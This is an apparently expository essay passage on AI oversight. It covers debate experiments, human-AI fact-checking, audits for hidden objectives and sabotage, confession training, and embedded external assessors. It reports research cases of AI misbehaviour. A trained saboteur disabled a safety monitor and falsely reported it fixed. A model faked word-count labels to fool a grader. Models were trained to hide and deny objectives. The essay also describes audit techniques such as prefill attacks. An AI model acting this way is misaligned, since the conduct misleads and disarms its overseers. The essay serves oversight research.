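where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who says "50%" at the start and stops scores −1. The average score was −0.89 for human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 for the other three conditions, so judges there would have scored better by refusing to choose. Extra rounds cost them points, and so did confident mistakes. A judge who is always 95% sure and is right 78% of the time averages −1.01 before paying for any rounds.

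### Does it help to ask questions?

Khan and colleagues measured the effect of the judge's questions separately from that of the opposing AI. Some judges read a finished debate, while others could question the debaters after each round. Both groups were equally accurate. With about 240 judgements per group, the researchers could have missed a difference of up to roughly six percentage points, but the questions clearly added less to accuracy than the opposing AI did.

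The benefit of questioning a lone adviser is harder to isolate, because every consultancy included questions. In one version the judge asked them, and in the other GPT-4-Turbo asked them and the judge read the transcript. The results did not differ significantly between the two versions, so people's questions were apparently no better than the model's.

The judges' mistakes suggest why. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. A judge who has never heard of the fuse is unlikely to ask about it, and if the adviser shows no contrary evidence, she can't tell whether it is hiding some or none exists. An opponent who has read the story doesn't have this problem. When judges got debates wrong, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

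Questioning worked better in the airport trial, where agents asked about things passengers should have known from their own lives. The AI adviser has read the whole story, so unexpected questions don't expose it in the same way.

### Newer tests of debate

Both early studies gave the judges questions on which they had no prior opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead used claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard a single adviser. The drop was largest among people who began with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

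*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, advised 507 people. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, with consultancy.

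The 16-point rise overstates the benefit of debate, because that group happened to start below chance. If the debates had only made people's answers random, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The debate group's final accuracy was 9 points higher than the other group's, but the percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points on that difference.

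Two other groups in the experiment strengthen the case for debate. Both read debates before discussing them, one with other people and the other with AI models. Before the discussion began, accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second. With all three groups pooled, accuracy rose from 48%, close to chance, to 59%. Debate probably helps, but 59% is far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported.

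The lack of verified quotations may explain much of the gap. In Khan and colleagues' study, debaters could quote from a text, and software marked the genuine quotations. Of the judges who gave feedback, 81% said they mostly relied on these quotations. When the researchers removed them, AI judges became less accurate because debaters could lie more easily. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no system for verifying quotations. The judges differed too, as Carro and colleagues used members of the public who saw one short debate, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges had been trained and selected.

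In both studies, combining several judges' votes helped. Khan and colleagues calculated that pooling up to six judgements on each debate, with more weight for confident judges, would raise accuracy to between 95% and 98%. In the 2026 study, a similar weighted vote reached 65.3%. When people discussed a debate after reading it, the discussion did not improve their accuracy (63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after), so collecting independent votes seems a better use of their time.

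In Carro and colleagues' study, people gained more from debate than AI models did, but all five commercial models were far more accurate than people both before and after it. The paper's title could give the impression that people were the better judges. GPT-5.2 went from 84.8% to 90.4% and Gemini 3 Flash from 92.9% to 96.0%. The other three commercial models did somewhat worse after the debates, with Claude Sonnet 4 falling from 85.3% to 78.9%. Three small open-source models also did worse, and one of them fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. High starting scores can't explain the lack of improvement. In another test, the researchers told the commercial models what to believe about each topic, truly in half the cases and falsely in the other half, so that they started near 50%. Three of the five still gained little or nothing. Debate is therefore an unreliable aid for AI judges, although Gemini 3 Flash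 would have been the best choice for anyone who only wanted to know which statement was true.

These statements were about published science, which the models had probably learned in training. Oversight is harder when the judge, whether a person or a weaker model, doesn't know the answer. Developers hope to use debate in training for such cases, with the judge's decisions as rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this use and cites work by Engels and co-authors that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, but all four games had lower success rates as the AI got stronger.

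### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

A company can also use people only where they are likely to do better than the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's model Gemini. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of especially careful human raters.

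An AI fact-checker searched the web and gave a verdict on each sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

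The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority for the rest:

| Sentences | Number | AI right | Human majority right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI confidence above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | not used |
| AI confidence 62% or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All, with each sentence going to the AI or to people | 1,918 | | 89.3% for the combination |

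This division makes the human reviewer's job much easier. By the same arithmetic as for earlier combinations of people and AI, someone reviewing all the verdicts would improve them overall only if they were about seven times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one. If they reviewed only the 280 uncertain sentences, being about one and a half times as likely would be enough.

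The gain of 1.6 percentage points is modest, about 30 more correct verdicts. It is also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured the result on. However, a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

### When AI help made raters worse

The researchers next gave raters various parts of the AI's output to help with the uncertain sentences. A new set of raters with no help were right 69.3% of the time. The only kind of help that clearly improved on this was search results with selected quotations from web pages, which raised accuracy to 73.3%. The reason shows up when the sentences are split by whether the AI's own verdict was right:

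| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Arguments for both verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, but they also agreed with it when it was wrong. This *over-reliance* cancelled out most of the benefit. Raters who saw only the quotations had something to evaluate without being told what to conclude.

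The last row of the table shows the results of a small debate, with one AI argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". The debate protected raters from over-reliance but gave them no measurable help. Unlike Khan and colleagues' judges, these raters could search the web, so they could find more of what an opponent would tell them on their own.

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with a majority vote of raters who saw the quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the company drew on the same pool of raters throughout. In a later round, individual raters working without AI help reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and combining the majority vote of such raters with the AI's confident verdicts reached 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the AI's full output, including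 its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

A company that divides work this way therefore has to keep measuring how well both the raters and the AI perform. The raters improved during the study, and the AI will improve too. As it does, people may outperform it on fewer sentences, and the company will find out only if it also sends people some of the AI's confident verdicts.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

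In all these experiments, the judge wants to know about the world. A developer may also want to know about the model itself, such as whether it behaves well for the reasons intended. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a seeded test of this at Anthropic.

Developers often train models with a *reward model*, a second AI that imitates human ratings. Researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude on fake documents describing these flaws, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when questioned.

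Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model:

| Team | Access | Result | Total researcher-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Found the objective | 31 |
| 3 | Training data and model's internals, but no sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

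A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can look up, such as one that becomes active when a text discusses flaws in reward models. Team 1's only investigator entered a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", saw which features were active, and used them to find the fake documents.

Team 3 relied on questioning the model. In a *prefill attack*, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The team wrote an opening in which the model reminds itself what not to mention, and collected hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search for these terms in the training data, where about one document in 10,000 was fake, when it found the fake documents by searching for a fictional character's name that had appeared in two places.

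Team 4 had no data to search. It got one striking answer when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but the team couldn't tell which of many possible explanations was right. The model would describe all 52 flaws to anyone who asked about the Oxford study by name, but nobody on the team knew the study existed.

### Why four teams aren't enough

Auditors may plausibly need training data, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without data. The teams also differed in size and experience, and Team 4 was the only one made up of people from outside Anthropic.

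Teams 1 and 2 weren't fully independent either, because they started as one team. The researchers split it after a member in New York solved the problem before most of the others in California were awake. The 1.5 hours is therefore one person's time on one morning. It isn't good evidence for sparse autoencoders, because the researchers later found that an ordinary search for documents similar in meaning to the same sentence would also have turned up a fake document.

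The test may also have been unusually easy for teams with data, because the fake documents stated the secret outright. If a model had picked up a bad objective from thousands of slightly flawed rewards, teams would have no such document to find. To compare kinds of access properly, researchers would need to assign many teams at random to each kind and test the teams on several models with different faults or none. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have released a copy of the model that other groups can use for such tests.

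### Newer audits, with AI doing most of the questioning

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic. They also included two models without this training, so they could count false alarms. When someone asked one of the saboteurs to fix a crashing safety monitor, it made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the service was fixed.

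An AI agent tested each of the five models in about 2,100 conversations and wrote a report. Samuel Bowman then had two hours to decide from the agent's results which models were saboteurs, the same job he does in Anthropic's real audits. He classified all five correctly, which coin tosses would do one time in 32. The agent's reports and average scores alone revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

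Bowman contributed by reading the individual conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on those conversations, but it lost the evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. This is good evidence that a person helped, but weaker evidence that a person is needed, because a developer could tell the agent to report the worst conversations separately. The next test should compare a person with an agent that does this. The saboteurs also didn't try to hide, so the result doesn't show that the audit would catch one that did.

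*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested AI investigators on 56 models, each trained to conceal one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Each behaviour was instilled in four ways. An investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. With the best tools, it succeeded just over half the time, even though it could submit up to ten guesses. There were no human investigators for comparison.

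One of the best tools had the model write the user's side of the conversation. This exposed a model that gave only glowing feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. An ordinary interviewer would have had to guess that the user's employer mattered. When the model wrote the users' messages, some of its imaginary users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, and the investigator could see that it treated them differently.

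### Training models to confess

Reviewing would be much easier if a model told people what it had done wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 to do this. After the model answers, the developer can ask for a *confession*, a separate report in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed and states whether the answer followed them. A second system rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the original answer.

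In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences, apparently to convince whoever was grading it, but said in its confession that it had not kept to the word counts. Anyone can check this by counting. The first sentence, marked 12, has 11 words, and the second, marked 18, has 19.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour and reports a false-negative rate of 4.4%. This is lower than the share of violations that went unconfessed, because it counts unconfessed violations as a share of *all* answers, including those with nothing to confess. The more useful figure for a reviewer is

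$$\text{share of violations missed} = \frac{\text{answers with an unconfessed violation}}{\text{answers with any violation}}$$

If the model broke its instructions in half of its answers, it failed to confess to 8.8% of the violations; if it broke them in a fifth, it failed to confess to 22%. Analytics Vidhya's *How Confessions Can Keep Language Models Honest?* (2025) gives rates of 7.6% in tests for made-up facts, 2.9% for scheming and 2.5% for following instructions. Reviewers would also need to know how often the model confesses to things it hasn't done, since false confessions waste their time.

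According to OpenAI, most violations that confessions missed involved ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't detected. This is reassuring because it suggests that most misses weren't deliberate lies, but it also limits what confessions can reveal. For example, an agent that guesses a child's ticket price and then treats the guess as fact would not confess to guessing.

OpenAI also tried rewarding both the answers and the confessions with a judge that was easy to fool. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. The experiment was small, and the result may not hold for a more capable model that is better at inventing stories.

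AuditBench shows that training can also make models less likely to admit to a behaviour. Before concealment training, models that had learned their behaviour from fake documents confessed to it in about 51% of answers to direct questions. After the more effective kind of concealment training, they confessed in about 2%. A denial from one of these models is almost no evidence that it lacks the behaviour, since models that have it fail to confess about 98% of the time. A reviewer who doesn't know how a model was trained therefore can't tell how much to trust its answers.

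### Which answers can someone check?

The verifiability approach to insurance claims asks claimants for details that an investigator could check. The same idea is useful with AI, and some of a model's answers are far easier to check than others:

| What the AI reports | What a reviewer can compare it with |
| --- | --- |
| The story says that Orla had the fuse | The text of the story |
| The tests ran and passed | The computer's own log, or a fresh run |
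| The letter broke the word limit | A word count |
| It has no hidden objective | Training data, internal activity and behaviour in new situations |

The first three questions have definite answers that don't depend on the model's honesty. A confession of this kind is useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because it shows a busy reviewer where to look. The last question is more like asking a claimant about their motives, and no single record can settle it.

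Interviewers can do some things with a model that they can't do with a person. They can ask the same question a thousand times in different words, without the model remembering earlier attempts. They can write the start of its answer. They can also test an explanation of the model's behavior by creating a situation in which that explanation predicts something unusual. Marks and colleagues did this to check that their model had the objective they intended. They gave it a news article about a newly invented flaw in reward models, for instance a preference for blocks of computer code, and then asked about something unrelated, such as solar panels. The model tended to put code blocks in its answers, but did so less when the article attributed the same kind of preference to other groups, such as mathematicians.

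An outsider could run that last test just by talking to the model, but only after someone had suggested reward models as the explanation. In the 2025 audit, the successful teams confirmed their suspicions in the training data, which developers rarely show to anyone outside the company. An outside assessor who can only talk to the model is in the same position as Team 4.

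## AI companies: outside assessors with access to staff and records

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who has staff-like access inside an AI company in order to check the company's claims. Suppose a company says that its monitoring software covers everything its AI agents do internally, and that no agent has ever attempted sabotage. An outsider can't find out whether this is true by talking to the model. The model has no information about which of its tasks went unmonitored, and the company may be using a stronger version that it has never released. Checking the claim requires seeing the records and talking to the people who keep them.

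Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model isn't enough. A model could do serious harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and what staff do after an alert.

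A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disagreed mainly on this point with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as one of its limitations. Records of a model's ordinary work help because that work is less likely to look like a test.

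### Checking a claim from the inside

An assessor might check the claim about monitoring as follows (the numbers are invented). The company's computing records show that its agents ran one million sessions in September, but the monitor's log contains only 920,000. The assessor asks an engineer about the other 80,000 and learns that one research team runs its agents on separate machines. The assessor then has an agent repeatedly do something harmless that looks like sabotage, on both sets of machines, and counts how often the monitor raises an alert. Comparing the computing records with the monitor's log is like matching a receipt to a card payment, and the staged sabotage is a seeded test.

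According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but that METR has not verified this. Finding vulnerabilities is the clearest practical benefit of access so far, because the company can then fix them. But the exercises don't show whether a model would have exploited them.

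### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

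OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than he had promised. Transluce, one of the four, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes another pilot, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms from all four.

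| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | Size or length | Limits on publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Six people, ongoing | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people, four months | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
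| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitors | Two planned assessments | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Redactions, and no published results on models OpenAI keeps internal |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal activity of models, to monitor and debug training | Researchers work inside OpenAI | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

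Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who contradicts the company may be giving Apollo a valuable tip, like employees who report workplace fraud, but OpenAI would have the most reason not to confirm that kind of statement. Apollo can still use the tip to decide which records to request, and it can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

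The other condition is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Apollo argues for embedding assessors partly on the grounds that the worst risks may come from those models. If so, the public will learn least about the models for which access is most useful. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish a list of the access it requested and didn't get, which should make an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing.

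### A low risk, for the wrong reason

Assessors already use private evidence. For a 2025 review, METR used internal documents, written answers from Anthropic and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a report from February 2026. METR staff read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, but they still didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Four companies then let METR test their strongest internal models and see the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

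The review that attracted the most attention was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20. It examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had announced METR's new access five days earlier, but the three reviewers worked without that access and read only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it requested no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

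Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

This distinction matters because capability is the one protection that disappears as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing one, to try, and to get past the safeguards:

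| | Company's estimate | Assessor's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is capable | 5% | 0.2% |
| It would try, if capable | 2% | 20% |
| The safeguards would fail, if it tried | 20% | 50% |
| Risk today (the product of the three) | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Risk from a later model that is certainly capable | 0.4% | 10% |

The company and the assessor agree exactly on the risk from today's model, but the assessor's estimate of the risk from the later model is 25 times the company's. A reader told only that an independent reviewer agreed the risk was low would miss this disagreement.

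The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that private records can change an informed reader's mind, even in a direction the company wouldn't have chosen. But the reviewers needed only an unredacted document, so this isn't evidence for placing assessors on site.

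### The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2"

METR's November work is a better test of access, because its staff spent time inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Bot Mutiny reports that from August 12 to October 29 METR, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The staff time adds up to roughly half a year of one person's work.

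METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, a combined index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Inside access reduced the uncertainty but did not remove it. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

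Outside access showed that Anthropic had described its own evidence too cautiously in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was arithmetically defensible, but most people would call 1.97 "about two".

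The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed so far, so we can't tell whether METR's review played any part.

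### Conclusions without the evidence

Readers can't check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since a safety assessment that speeds up everyone's AI research would partly defeat its purpose. But METR says the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

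Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR disclosed this, and also that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR adds that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, which is a more lasting pressure than one job offer.

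Nobody has yet measured how much assessments generally improve when assessors have more access. A company and its assessors could test this by planting faults in some copies of the company's records, such as a monitor that skips one kind of task, and leaving other copies clean. One team would get the public report, another the internal report, and a third the records and interviews as well. Even if the third team did best, the extra access would improve safety only if the company acted on the findings.

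### Do resident bank examiners reduce risk?

Large banks have government examiners who work in their offices, read confidential records and question staff. Anthropic likens METR's team to these examiners, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar comparison in September. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few people and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

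There is good evidence that bank examiners reduce risk, although simple comparisons would hide this effect because examiners spend more time at troubled banks. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) avoids this problem by using a natural experiment. In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and four other states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff didn't move with it, so the institutions received much less scrutiny for a while. They took more risks than institutions in other districts, growing faster and making more risky property loans, and more of them later failed. Texas had an oil and property bust in the same decade, which makes the comparison less clean, but the institutions' behavior did not cause the move.

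Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found a similar effect for a more recent period in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). Supervisors pay most attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank can get more attention than another of the same size because the other banks in its district are smaller. The banks that got more attention had safer loans and steadier results, and they grew and earned about as much as the others.

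An examiner's employer also matters. Some American banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues showed in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state examiners did.

All of these examiners had legal powers. A bank can't cancel an examination halfway through, and its supervisor can order it to change. METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, in that it can publish its conclusions about a company. Publication may put pressure on an AI company through its customers, investors or government, but the banking studies didn't test the effect of publicity.

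Even examiners with legal powers can fail to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The banking evidence therefore supports giving outsiders both access and the power to require changes much more strongly than it supports giving them access alone.

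### Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what makes outside auditors honest. Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so the auditor had a reason to please the factory.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random:

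- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so the factories no longer chose them.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Technical staff returned to a random sample of factories to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors' reports under the old system were almost worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, when repeat measurements showed that 59% did, so they caught at most 12% of the offenders. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't.

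The factories' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of the other factories, about enough to move an average factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to the 42nd. The biggest polluters made most of the reductions. This is the strongest evidence here that changing the terms of an outside check can reduce harm, because factories were randomly assigned to the new system and the researchers measured the pollution itself.

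The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the treated factories got them all together. Truthful reports probably worked only because the regulator could punish the worst offenders. In a related Gujarat experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and her co-authors arranged extra inspections for randomly chosen factories, but compliance rose only slightly. They argue that the regulator was already concentrating its own inspections on the worst polluters, so many of the extra visits went to factories it was unlikely to punish.

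### How independent are the AI assessors?

The AI companies have come closer to Gujarat's standards on payment than on the rest. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. METR can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

But the companies still choose their assessors. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who will work there. That is reasonable for security, but OpenAI could also use it to keep out its toughest critics. Goodfire's position is the least like an auditor's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which may be very useful for safety but isn't an independent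 check.

None of the published terms include anything like Gujarat's repeat measurements, in which a second team redoes part of the first team's work. This seems the most valuable thing to add. If Anthropic can't release the evidence behind METR's estimate, it could let another evaluator analyse the same data under the same confidentiality rules and publish its own estimate. Readers could then compare the two.

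Repeating an assessment is harder than repeating a pollution reading, though, because particulates have a legal limit and a standard measurement method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to be proved wrong. She wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can develop those methods. A second evaluator with private access would partly substitute for publication.

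### When the audit becomes paperwork

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often end up checking whether an organisation has a system of controls instead of whether the controls work. Organisations respond by getting better at producing documents. Hospital trials have had a similar problem, with monitors spending much of their time checking the dates beside signatures.

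The same thing could easily happen at AI companies. An assessor can confirm that a company has a monitoring policy, a log and a 70-page risk assessment without learning whether the monitor would catch a sabotaging agent. Reading documents is also the part of the job that will be easiest for AI to do. METR already used the free tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis, and Anthropic's August report contains a review by Claude of the company's main risk assessment. Such a review may well find mistakes, but Claude is made by the company being assessed, and its review can't replace someone with the standing to demand a missing log and report publicly if the company refuses to provide it.

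Companies would find it much harder to pass a staged sabotage test with paperwork. Assessors could run a fair trial within one company by randomly choosing some of its agent systems for unannounced tests and sending the results to someone who can order repairs. The other systems would get only a document review. Six months later, a different team would stage new incidents on all of them. If the tested systems caught no more of these than the others, the company would learn that its audits weren't making it safer.
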